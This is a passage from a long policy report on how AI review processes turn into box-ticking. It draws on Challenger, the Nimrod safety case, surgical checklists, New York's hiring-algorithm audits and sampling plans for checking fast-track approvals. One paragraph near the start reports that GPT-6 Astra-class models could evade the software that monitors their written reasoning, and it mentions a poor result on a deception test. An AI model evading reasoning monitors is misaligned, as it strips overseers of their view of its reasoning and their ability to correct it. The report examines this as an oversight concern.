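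The GPT-4o decision was a serious failure of review but not a clear case of normalization of deviance, because OpenAI's account does not describe standards for acceptable risk that loosened from one update to the next. The company failed to measure a type of harm and then gave too little weight to the people who had partly noticed it. The decision does resemble the argument on the eve of the Challenger launch, since in both cases the people who urged caution relied on professional judgment while those who wanted to proceed had numbers.

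The Astra decision is evidence that standards at AI companies don't only fall. A poor result on deception helped stop a launch in 2026, whereas in 2025 it would mostly have gone into a record of progress. The change followed safety problems, including the GPT-4o withdrawal and the Hugging Face incident, which is when Barkett and colleagues would expect learning to occur. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that stricter requirements are slowing the company's releases.

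Reading too much into one refusal would be a mistake. OpenAI gave up little, since it had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* records. The warning was also much stronger than in 2025. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to block launches over qualitative concerns even when the metrics looked good. The Astra 6.1 decision does not test that promise, because this time the metrics looked bad. Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, but argues that a private company should not make such a decision.

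A less publicized finding may be a better test of whether OpenAI's standards hold. Before releasing the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI found that models of that class could evade the software that monitors their written reasoning. It said this happened largely in tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall to violate safety restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. It also said it took the trend seriously and was still investigating. OpenAI's explanation is reasonable, but the first explanation for the eroded O-ring was reasonable too. If later models evade the monitors more easily and OpenAI accepts each increase because the last one did no visible harm, its standard will have drifted in the way Vaughan described.

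## When completed paperwork stands in for judgment

NASA's engineers thoroughly documented the damaged O-rings, but NASA launched the shuttle anyway. Organizations keep such records to show that someone has thought about a danger, but people can complete the paperwork without doing that thinking. The result is compliance theater, which can happen even when everyone involved is honest.

### How the record becomes the goal

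Suppose a manager at a benefits agency wants staff to think about whom a new chatbot might harm. The manager cannot observe thinking, so they require every project to submit an impact assessment with a box for "affected groups". Finished assessments are easy to count, so the manager starts reporting the share of projects that have one. Teams learn which answers reviewers question and which they don't. Someone shares a paragraph that got through so that others can reuse it. Reviewers with long queues begin to check only that the box contains text. A year later, the manager reports 100 percent completion, but the agency may know less about whom its chatbots hurt than it did when staff argued about it in meetings.

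In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt many of their offices, plans and procedures because outsiders expect a proper organization to have them. These structures bring legitimacy and funding whether or not they improve the work. If they get in the way, the organization "decouples" them, in Meyer and Rowan's term, from what staff actually do and avoids inspections that would expose the gap. Schools, for example, keep careful track of teachers' credentials but seldom examine what happens in class. The article illustrates the theory with examples but does not test it.

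Michael Power, an accounting professor, made a related argument about Britain in *The Audit Society* (1997). Audits had spread from company accounts to hospitals and universities. Auditors could not check all the work, so they often checked the organization's own systems for controlling it. Organizations then had a reason to make themselves easy to audit. Power warned that an audit can become detached from the work or reshape the work around what auditors can check. An AI team that tests only for the harms listed on its form has the second problem. Power interpreted British cases and did not measure whether audited organizations performed worse than others.

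Lauren Edelman, who studied law and organizations, had more systematic evidence. US civil rights law banned discrimination at work but left employers unsure how to comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman used a survey of 346 organizations to trace when they set up antidiscrimination offices and rules. She argued that these structures let employers display compliance while keeping much of their freedom over hiring and promotion. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues analyzed 1,024 federal court opinions and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures, often without asking whether they worked. An employer's paperwork could therefore help determine what the law accepted as compliance. Neither study measured how much discrimination remained.

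Deng and colleagues suggest that this kind of symbolic compliance may already be emerging in AI, where companies are setting up committees and review procedures under similarly vague rules. The US Justice Department's use of a single sentence to justify 32 AI ratings may be an example.

### Reviews that cannot change anyone's mind

The safety engineering paper *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) defines probative blindness as a property of an activity that gives people more confidence in safety than is justified by the knowledge it provides about real problems. The term applies only when someone has carried out a specific activity, people expected it to reveal something about safety, and the organization's beliefs stayed the same afterward.

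A review can be nearly worthless as evidence of safety if it passes most dangerous proposals, and the signed form doesn't show whether it does. Suppose 5 percent of proposals are dangerous and a review passes 99 percent of the safe ones. If it also passes 90 percent of the dangerous ones, a proposal that passes still has about a 4.6 percent chance of being dangerous. If it passes only 20 percent of the dangerous ones, the chance falls to about 1 percent.

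Rae and Alexander found examples in the official reports on four accidents. One concerned the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787. The battery maker short-circuited a cell by driving a nail through it, and concluded from this single documented test that the damage would not spread to other cells. Another supplier, Thales, used that conclusion in its risk analysis, Boeing reviewed the analysis, and US regulators reviewed Boeing's work. In the safety assessment, the estimated chance of a cell venting smoke was less than one in ten billion flight hours. Two batteries failed within the fleet's first 52,000 hours. An AI agency that relies on a vendor's summary of a contractor's test can likewise end up with several documents that all depend on very little evidence.

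Completing paperwork can even lead an organization to overlook risks it already knew about. In February 2009, industry representatives told officials planning an Australian home insulation program about deaths in New Zealand involving foil insulation. The officials then held risk workshops and hired consultants, but the finished risk register left out training and workplace safety. Officials later said they had relied on the consultants as experts, while the consultants said they had only run the process and the department had supplied the expertise. Four installers died, two of them electrocuted when they used metal staples on foil.

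A good test can also fail if people explain away the result. During the Deepwater Horizon pressure test, rising pressure in the drill pipe indicated that the cement had failed, but the crew attributed it to a "bladder effect" and accepted a reassuring reading from a different pipe.

Rae and Alexander think several conditions encourage probative blindness, including a shift of purpose from safety to compliance and a belief that a successful review finds no problems. They present these as hypotheses, since they examined four known disasters with hindsight and had no comparison group. Their definition needs care, because a rigorous review of a safe system will often leave everyone's beliefs unchanged too. It is more useful to ask whether any result could have changed the decision.

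### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Britain's Ministry of Defence had one for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft built in the 1960s. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Independent reported that a military inquiry blamed fuel that leaked onto a hot-air pipe shortly after the aircraft refueled in flight.

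The government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the wider causes. In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and said it had missed the key dangers. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the ministry's Nimrod project team drew it up, with the defense company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

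Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and this affected what they looked for. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* highlights that the review described the safety case as an "archaeological" exercise, in which staff dug up design data and old documents to demonstrate that the aircraft was safe. They were not asked to look for gaps. An AI team has much the same task if its form includes the instruction "describe the safeguards in place" but no question about how they might fail.

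The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, criticizes BAE Systems for leaving about 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified" while giving its customer the impression that the analysis was complete. QinetiQ supported the work without reading BAE's reports, and the ministry's team signed it off.

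The errors went unchallenged partly because everyone could assume that someone else had checked. The ministry had hired a manufacturer that knew the aircraft and an adviser that was supposed to be independent, but it had also, in the review's words, "outsourced its thinking". Meanwhile, the ministry was reorganizing and trying to meet savings targets, and safety "slipped off the top of the agenda", according to a chapter of the review posted by UKMAMS OBA, a veterans' association. The fleet got less attention than before, although it needed more because it was aging.

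BAE responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", and QinetiQ said it would learn from the report, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Some doubt about the cause is fair, since most of the wreckage disappeared. But the safety case would have been inadequate even if XV230 had landed safely, because so many of its hazards were still open.

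Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that people would set out to find risks. Rae and Alexander doubt that a new label would be enough. The Military Aviation Authority, Britain's military air safety regulator, still uses the old name, but its manual on safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod.

### One surgical checklist, two results

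The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items. Before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room, the operating team stops to confirm details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether antibiotics have been given. Two large studies in the *New England Journal of Medicine* compared surgery before and after hospitals adopted a checklist, and found very different results.

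In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues introduced the WHO checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, rich and poor. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues compared health records from 101 hospitals for the three months before and the three months after each adopted a checklist. The province had required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one.

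| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | 3,733 patients | 109,341 procedures |
| After adoption | 3,955 patients | 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

Both declines in the 2009 study were statistically significant, but neither of the corresponding changes in Ontario was. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because Ontario's 95 percent confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20 percent fall to a 3 percent rise. That range excludes anything close to the near-halving in the eight hospitals.

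Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher, argued in an accompanying editorial that the checklist probably failed in Ontario because staff had not really used it. Nearly all the hospitals reported almost perfect compliance, but these figures were self-reported, and ticking the boxes takes much less effort than stopping to talk. The hospitals in the 2009 study had local teams introducing the checklist and researchers collecting data. Even there, the share of patients who received all six tracked safety steps rose only from 34 to 57 percent. A hospital that reports close to 100 percent may be measuring something less demanding.

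There are other explanations. Neither study had a control group, so the eight hospitals might have improved partly because researchers were watching, or for unrelated reasons. Those hospitals also had more room to improve. At the four in richer countries, deaths fell from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, which could have been chance. People can say "they didn't really use it" about any checklist that fails, so that explanation is weak unless someone measures use separately from results.

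Later evidence gives Leape's explanation some support. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial that introduced the checklist to surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals in random order. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent. A carefully introduced checklist can therefore help, though this does not prove that poor implementation caused the Ontario result. The safest lesson for an AI program is that a high completion rate does not show that a checklist is working, because Ontario's rate was close to perfect and researchers could not detect a benefit to patients.

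### New York City's hiring-algorithm audits

New York City has tried to regulate hiring software by requiring a document. Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and information about the audit is public, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023.

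An independent auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and racial group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with it, though other discrimination laws would apply.

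Employers also decide whether the law covers them. The law applies only if they rely on a tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how they describe their hiring process.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, since they might not use automated hiring tools, might have decided that the law did not cover theirs, or might have sent notices privately. The researchers called this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell a missing audit from an unnecessary one. Of the 26 employers that answered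 their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The audits that employers published looked reassuring, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But several auditors said in a companion study that clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. An employer with a bad result has a reason to withhold it, since fines under the local law reach at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a published disparity could be used in a much more expensive discrimination case.

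A larger study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), was less reassuring. It covered 116 audits published through early November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of them. In 83 percent, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, which can hide a low ratio. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, giving women a ratio of 0.9, and 20 more applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, the true ratio would be 0.75.

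Gerchick and colleagues calculated this kind of worst case for the published ratios and found that 70 percent could have been below 0.8. They accept that missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the share fell to 28 percent.

Some audits contained hardly any information about the tool. At least one used applicant scores produced by a random number generator, and another used test data that gave every group the same selection rate. Employers may rely on an audit of data pooled from many companies, even though that data might include little or none of their own. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

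Many of these practices were legal. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer that wants a clean report can look for an auditor who makes those choices in its favor.

The city's checks on the audits were weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

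Enforcement depended on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75 percent never reached the department. The department's reviewers also didn't use their own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. An inspector would learn more from watching a tool rank applicants than from rereading the published summary.

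### What people who do this work report

Most of the evidence from inside companies comes from the people who fill in the forms. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies, more than 120 of which mention that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Employees in several studies feared that a lack of time and staff was turning their processes into "check-the-box" exercises. Some said that short deadlines had limited them to superficial tests for bias.

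Using a software tool can become an empty routine as easily as filling in a form can. In one of the studies, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit, which would have made their reports look unusually thorough, but they didn't understand what the results meant. They then picked some of the metrics to justify the model.

Reviewers often lack authority as well. Some researchers have proposed algorithm review boards modeled on institutional review boards, which themselves have no accepted measure of effectiveness. Deng and colleagues found that algorithm review boards are still rare in companies and often lack clear powers, resources or a place in the development process. Employees also described resistance from leaders when responsible AI work would cost money or delay a launch, so reviewers may find it easier to ask for more documentation than for more time.

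Some companies count good documentation toward employees' performance targets, which has kept employees working on it despite the effort. But if managers judge only whether the document exists, the same target will encourage the behavior employees complain about.

These studies show that the complaints are common, but not how many assessments involve no real judgment. Of the 161 studies, 106 relied mainly on interviews and only two used controlled experiments. Most also examined older kinds of machine learning, so they provide little direct evidence about teams building generative AI.

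### Why forms are still worth having

Removing forms would not restore the judgment they are meant to record. People forget things, especially under pressure, and a well-timed question can remind them. In one study, practitioners said Google's *People + AI Guidebook*, a set of design guidelines, had revealed risks to customers that they had overlooked. In another, data scientists and product managers adapted a fairness checklist to their own projects and built it into their normal work. New York's reviewers did not use the city's enforcement workbook, which might have helped them.

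Even a poor record can later help expose a failure. Haddon-Cave could show that the Nimrod analysis was unfinished because BAE had written "Open" beside the hazards. Gerchick and colleagues could identify random scores because employers had to publish information about their audits. Without those documents, the people responsible could more easily have claimed that they had done the work.

Forms can also protect people who object. A nurse who interrupts a surgeon to ask about antibiotics risks less if the checklist requires the question. Deng and colleagues report that employees often cite regulations to win support for responsible AI work, so they don't have to argue on ethical grounds alone. Most of the evidence for this benefit is testimony, and a form gives little protection if managers can punish the person who fills it in honestly. Still, an engineer who has to leave a required box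 blank is more likely to be heard than one who raises a vague concern in a meeting.

### Signs of a working form

Someone with access to an agency's files can look for signs that its forms influence decisions.

| What to examine | Working form | Empty form |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Describe this system's users, data and known failures | Would fit another project unchanged |
| Timing | Written while the team could still change the plan | Written after the team had committed to a launch |
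| Reviewer's comments | Question particular pieces of evidence | Consist of a signature and a date |
| Unresolved problems | Have an owner, a deadline and a consequence if nobody fixes them | Say "further work required" beside an approval |
| Decisions | Some plans changed, and the file shows which answer led to the change | Every plan came out as it went in |

An easy test for the first sign is to remove the project names from ten assessments and ask a colleague who knows the projects to match each assessment to its project. Guessing would get one right on average, so a score of two or three suggests that the answers contain little information about the systems. The test should exclude nearly identical tools, since their assessments ought to look alike.

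Specific answers are weaker evidence than they used to be, because a language model can fill in a form with plausible details about any project in seconds. Details that people can only get by working with the system are harder to fake. For the benefits chatbot, these might include which questions it answered wrongly in testing, which claimants tried it, and what the team changed as a result.

Changed decisions are the best sign that a review involved judgment, but an agency should not set a quota for them, because teams would soon learn to submit plans with an obvious flaw to remove. A careful team may also submit a sound plan that needs no changes, so the agency has to look at many files before drawing a conclusion. It can also ask the people who approve projects which answer on the form would have led them to refuse. If none of them can name one, the form had no influence on their approvals.

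## Checking fast-track approvals by random sample

A fast-track file often contains little beyond the project team's own answers. If the team mistakenly described a claims-ranking tool as a summarizer, rereading the file will not expose the mistake. Someone outside the team has to examine a random sample of approved uses as closely as a full review would have. Without this check, an organization cannot know how many high-risk uses its sorting missed.

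In the earlier example of sorting errors, full review received 45 high-risk uses. The share of high-risk uses that sorting caught, *s* in the detection formula, is 45 divided by the sum of 45 and the number missed. The missed uses are all in the fast track, so *s* can't be calculated from full review alone.

### How many approvals to re-examine

That example had 860 fast-track approvals in a year, five of them high-risk. Suppose the agency picks 86 at random and examines them in full. The chance that all five missed uses stay out of the sample is:

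774/860 × 773/859 × 772/858 × 771/857 × 770/856 ≈ 0.59

Each fraction is the chance that one more missed use is left out of the sample, given that the ones before it were. The sample therefore has about a 41 percent chance of including at least one missed use. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, gives the general formula. Factories use it for batches of parts, but it works equally well for billing records and other paperwork.

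| Approvals re-examined | Share of the 860 | Chance of including a missed use | Time at 40 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 5% | 23% | 1,720 hours |
| 86 | 10% | 41% | 3,440 hours |
| 172 | 20% | 67% | 6,880 hours |
| 387 | 45% | 95% | 15,480 hours |

The largest sample would take almost three times as long as the 140 full reviews in the same example, which would defeat the purpose of a fast track. Reviewers could save time by checking only whether each use was in the right tier, since a meeting summarizer with no access to claimants' records doesn't need a bias test. But they would still have to look at the system and its permissions, not just the form.

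Finding no missed high-risk uses in a sample of 86 is weak evidence that the fast track contains few of them. The agency would find none 59 percent of the time if there were five, and about one time in 18 even if there were 27. Finding two or more is stronger evidence that sorting has got worse. If the number of missed uses rose from five to 15, the chance of finding at least two would rise from about 8 percent to about 45 percent. An agency with a small fast track should therefore add up its results over several years, as long as the sorting rules stay the same.

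Larger programs have an advantage because they can check a smaller share of their approvals. A program with 8,600 approvals and 50 missed uses would need to check about 500 files, or 6 percent of the total, for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missed use. That chance depends much more on the number of files sampled than on the percentage, so the work of checking grows far more slowly than the number of approvals.

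### Weighting the sample toward doubtful cases

An agency can catch more mistaken approvals by sampling more heavily where mistakes are likely. It might treat an approval as doubtful if the team's answers fell just short of a higher tier, if the team changed an answer after seeing the first rating, or if the system later gained new permissions. Suppose 172 of the 860 approvals are doubtful. The agency re-examines 60 of these and 26 of the other 688, choosing at random within each group.

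| Where the five missed uses are | Chance of finding at least one: 86 purely at random | Chance of finding at least one: weighted sample |
|---|---|---|
| Four among the doubtful, one elsewhere | 41% | 83% |
| One among the doubtful, four elsewhere | 41% | 44% |
| All five elsewhere | 41% | 18% |

Weighting the sample toward the doubtful group doubles the chance of success if the agency has a good idea of what a mistake looks like, and halves it if the agency is completely wrong. If the agency put all 86 re-examinations into that group, it could never discover that it was wrong. Teams would also learn which answers lead to re-examination and avoid giving them.

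The random portion also lets the agency estimate how many uses it missed. Each file examined in the doubtful group represents about three files, while each one examined elsewhere represents about 26. A missed use found among the supposedly safe files therefore suggests many more missed uses overall than one found in the doubtful group, although an estimate based on one case is very rough. If reviewers pick only the files that look suspicious, they may find plenty of mistakes but cannot calculate a rate for the whole fast track.

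### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

A fixed sample takes no account of what reviewers have been finding. In 1943 Harold Dodge, a statistician in the Bell Telephone system, published a plan for production lines that adjusts the amount of inspection automatically. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes how it works:

1. Inspect every item until *i* in a row are free of defects.
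2. Then inspect only a random fraction *f* of the items.
3. As soon as one of these is defective, go back to inspecting everything.

Inspectors replace each defective item they find with a good one. If each item has the same chance *p* of being defective, the average fraction inspected, *F*, and the defect rate that remains are:

*F* = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)ⁱ)

outgoing defect rate = *p*(1 − *F*)

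Suppose 2 percent of items are defective, *i* is 50 and *f* is one tenth. Inspectors check everything for about 87 items on average before they get 50 good ones in a row. They then sample for about 500 items, checking 50, before they find a defect. They therefore inspect 137 of the 587 items in each cycle, or about 23 percent, and about 1.5 percent of the output is still defective.

| Incoming defect rate | Share inspected | Outgoing defect rate |
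|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 23% | 1.5% |
| 4% | 46% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.4% |

The defect rate after inspection never rises above about 2.2 percent, because inspectors check more items as quality falls. An AI office could use the same plan. It would fully examine every proposal until 50 low-tier ratings in a row proved correct, then check one in ten.

Dodge's plan would be much less effective on the 860 approvals, because only about 0.6 percent of them are mistakes. It would examine about 13 percent of them and leave more than four of the five missed uses in place. Once sampling began, an average of about 1,720 approvals, or two years' worth, would pass before it found a mistake. The plan controls common defects well, but it takes effect only after some are found.

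Later versions change what happens after inspectors find a defect. Returning to full inspection after every defect disrupts the work, so one version does so only if a second defect turns up soon after the first. Another version has inspectors check the whole group that the defective item came from. AI reviewers should copy this latter version. If they find that a team misread the question about access to benefits, they should check every approval in which someone gave the same answer.

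### Skipping batches and changing the level of inspection

SQC Online's *Switching Between Screening and Sampling According to CSP-1* explains that Dodge's plan can also work with batches instead of single items. In this version, called skip-lot sampling, inspectors let some batches through without taking a sample once a supplier has delivered enough good ones in a row. An agency might check a team's approvals every month at first, then in one randomly chosen month out of four.

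Many factories also vary how strictly they inspect each batch. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) sets out three levels, starting with normal inspection, and rules for moving between them.

| Change | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Inspectors reject two batches out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | They accept five batches in a row |
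| Normal to reduced | They accept at least ten in a row with few defects in the samples, and production is steady |
| Reduced to normal | They reject a batch, or production becomes irregular |
| Tightened to a halt | They reject a total of five batches during tightened inspection |

*Attribute Sampling Plans* gives an example for batches of 1,201 to 3,200 items in which the buyer will tolerate 1.5 percent defective. Under normal inspection, the buyer samples 125 items and accepts the batch if no more than five are defective. Under tightened inspection, the sample size is the same but only three defective items are allowed. Under reduced inspection, the buyer samples only 50 items.

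Under these rules, suppliers qualify for lighter inspection slowly and can easily lose it. After a halt, acceptance cannot resume until the supplier has corrected the problem. *MIL-STD-1916*, another US military standard, also requires the supplier to correct the cause of a problem before inspection returns from tightened to normal. An AI office without such rules can easily cut its checks during a busy month and never restore them.

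In January 2026, ISO added skip-lot sampling to the switching rules in its standard *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), with guidance on which producers and products qualify. Vandenbemden notes in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (2026) that "supplier" in the new rules includes internal teams that release work to the next stage, much as a project team submits a proposal for approval.

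ISO's standard covers batches from one producer using one process, and users must apply it separately to each producer. An AI office should likewise keep separate records for each team, so that a careful team's clean record does not reduce checks on a careless one. But a team that submits three proposals a year would need almost 17 years to produce 50 correct ratings in a row. Most teams will never submit enough proposals to earn lighter checks on their own, and pooling their records assumes that the teams are equally careful.

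### How well factory sampling fits AI review

Factory methods have worked on paperwork before. *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production* (Girshick, 1948) describes a related plan that the US Census Bureau used to limit clerks' errors in coding records and punching cards. But a supervisor can check a census code in moments, and wrong codes all do about the same harm, whereas AI approvals take longer to check and some wrong ones do more harm than others.

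Dodge's formulas assume that inspectors catch every defect in the items they examine. If they missed half, then in the example with a 2 percent defect rate they would see a rate of only 1 percent. They would inspect 16 percent of items instead of 23 and leave 1.8 percent of the output defective instead of 1.5. Careless inspection makes quality look better, and the plan then cuts inspection further. Checking every file would not fix this, because the same reviewers would have less time for each one. An AI office needs to test its re-reviewers separately, for example with seeded cases, before it can trust a run of clean results.

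The formulas also count every defect equally. If one of the five missed uses could cut off thousands of people's benefits and the other four could cause only minor annoyance, a 10 percent sample has a 41 percent chance of finding at least one of the five but only a 10 percent chance of finding the serious one. The Department of Defense's standard separates critical defects, which are dangerous to people or could disable a major piece of equipment, from major and minor ones, and applies the switching rules to each class independently. Its plans are not meant for acceptable defect rates below one in 10,000.

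An AI office can classify its mistakes in the same way, but should not rely on sampling to catch potentially catastrophic uses. If a system can make payments or deny benefits, the office should confirm the system's tier every time, however good the team's record is. Sampling can then measure how often the office gets the remaining, less dangerous cases wrong.

Past results are also a poor guide if the technology changes, and a vendor's update can change an AI system that the agency approved last year. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) argue in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that assurance about a model's behavior goes out of date faster than assurance about the surrounding controls or governance. They cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. In that time, an agency making 860 approvals a year would make about 260 and, if it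 sampled one in ten, re-examine only about 26.

Dodge's plan is slow to detect a sudden drop in quality. When inspectors sample one item in ten, an average of nine defective items get through before they catch one. An AI office should therefore go back to full examination whenever a widely used model changes, without waiting for the sample to reveal a problem. It should also re-examine some existing approvals that depend on the old model, which a factory plan has no reason to do.

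Teams may also respond to the inspection itself. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still limits the outgoing defect rate when quality is unstable. With *i* at 50 and *f* at one tenth, Hryniewicz's formula puts that limit at 15 percent, compared with 2.2 percent when quality is stable. Critics consider 15 percent unrealistic because reaching it would take what Hryniewicz calls an omniscient "evil demon" that tries to outsmart the inspector. A project team is not omniscient, but it could hold back an awkward proposal until it heard that the office had stopped checking everything. The office can make this harder by not announcing when it changes levels.

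The timing of the check also matters. Dodge's inspectors remove a defect before the item ships, but an AI office that re-examines approvals months later may find a system already harming people. Holding each sampled use until someone has examined it would prevent this, but a tenth of low-risk teams would lose the quick answer the fast track is meant to give. A reasonable compromise is to hold only the doubtful cases and check the others soon after launch.

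### New York's self-certified building plans

Audits of self-certified work in New York City show what random checks can find and how easily they can lapse. Since 1995, the city has let licensed architects and engineers skip its review by certifying that their own building plans follow the rules. The aim was to clear a backlog of plans, according to Insurance Journal (2008). In Architectural Record's *Should architects self-certify building plans*, one architect said self-certification could save three or four months.

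New York City relied on random audits to keep applicants honest. According to the City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the Department of Buildings’s Audit* (2011), the Department of Buildings was supposed to audit about 20 percent of self-certified applications within ten business days of issuing a permit. Auditors checked features such as fire protection, exits and access for people with disabilities. If an applicant did not resolve the auditors' objections, the department could revoke the permit.

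Published results, including those in The Real Deal's *Buildings department audits plunge as agency closes loophole* (2022), show high error rates.

| Period | Self-certified work audited | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 600 new-building permits | 41% drew notices of possible permit revocation | Architectural Record |
| 2007 | New-building permits | 51% drew such notices | Architectural Record |
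| 2008 | 869 plans | 84% drew objections | Insurance Journal |
| Fiscal year 2010 | 5,543 applications | 20.1% drew revocation notices for substantive problems | New York City Comptroller |
| 2018 to 2021 | Audited jobs | 29% to 44% a year led to threats to revoke the professional's self-certification privileges | The Real Deal |

The rates vary so much partly because the audits covered different kinds of work and counted different things. A revocation notice is more serious than an objection, which can concern something the architect fixes in an afternoon. The 869 plans also may not have been a random sample. Even for new-building plans in 2006, Architectural Record gives two figures: 41 percent drew revocation notices and 57 percent failed to comply with building codes. An AI office should define what counts as a missed high-risk use before it starts sampling, or it will not be able to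 compare one year's results with the next.

These rates do not predict how many AI approvals are wrong. Building plans must meet many detailed rules, and the city allowed self-certification even for new buildings, which an AI program would probably place in a higher tier. But the people certifying the plans were licensed professionals who risked losing that privilege. An AI team filling in a questionnaire usually has less training in the rules and less to lose, so an organization has little reason to assume its teams' answers are accurate.

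The Department of Buildings also skipped many of its audits. In fiscal year 2010 it selected 10,094 applications for audit but audited only 5,543, or 55 percent, which cut the actual sampling rate from about 20 percent to 11. Officials told the Comptroller that auditors might skip assigned audits if they had too much work or managers gave them other urgent tasks. If the skipped applications were like the audited ones, about 900 of them had substantive problems. The skipped applications may have been worse, since a busy auditor has a reason to put off the most complicated files. In Brooklyn and Queens, the sample did not represent all types of application.

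Five years later, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the Department of Buildings’ Controls* (2016) found that the department was still auditing just over half the required number. In April 2016 the department replaced the 20 percent requirement with a "representative" sample based on risk, before it had finished deciding which risks to consider. Focusing on risky projects made sense, but the Comptroller warned that a smaller sample could leave more problems undetected. citymeetings.nyc's *Risk-based auditing and self-certified plans* (2024) reports that by March 2024 self-certified plans made up about 50 to 60 percent of filings, and that officials were considering violations and unpaid debts when choosing what to audit.

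A related program had similar delays. After building owners certified that they had corrected safety violations, the department randomly selected some for reinspection. It failed to reinspect 73 percent of these within 90 days and took 639 days to reach one of them, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Stringer Audit Uncovers DOB Delays in Addressing Building Safety Violations*.

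The department had a written sampling rule and a program that chose the files, but too few people to examine them. This is some of the clearest evidence that scrutiny can weaken under a heavy workload. An AI office that promises to re-examine 10 percent of its approvals should set aside staff for the work and report how many of the selected files they finished.

### Auditing AI approvals

Published error rates for AI fast tracks are much harder to find. Meta says it audits its automated approvals but has not released the results. Outside checks on leading AI developers include technical tests and security certificates, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that they also cover whether the companies follow their own safety frameworks. The nearest AI example is New York State's recheck of New York City's hiring-tool reviews, which found far more potential problems than the city had.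 But the recheck tested enforcement of a disclosure law, so it doesn't show how many dangerous tools reached employers.

Some organizations cannot draw a proper sample because they have no full list of their AI uses. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that New York City still lacks a complete inventory of its agencies' AI tools. Agencies report their own tools, and some risk assessments are voluntary. The city says its latest annual report, published in March 2026, listed a record number of tools, but a sample drawn from that list would miss any tool that nobody reported. Auditors could look for unreported tools in purchasing records and software logs.

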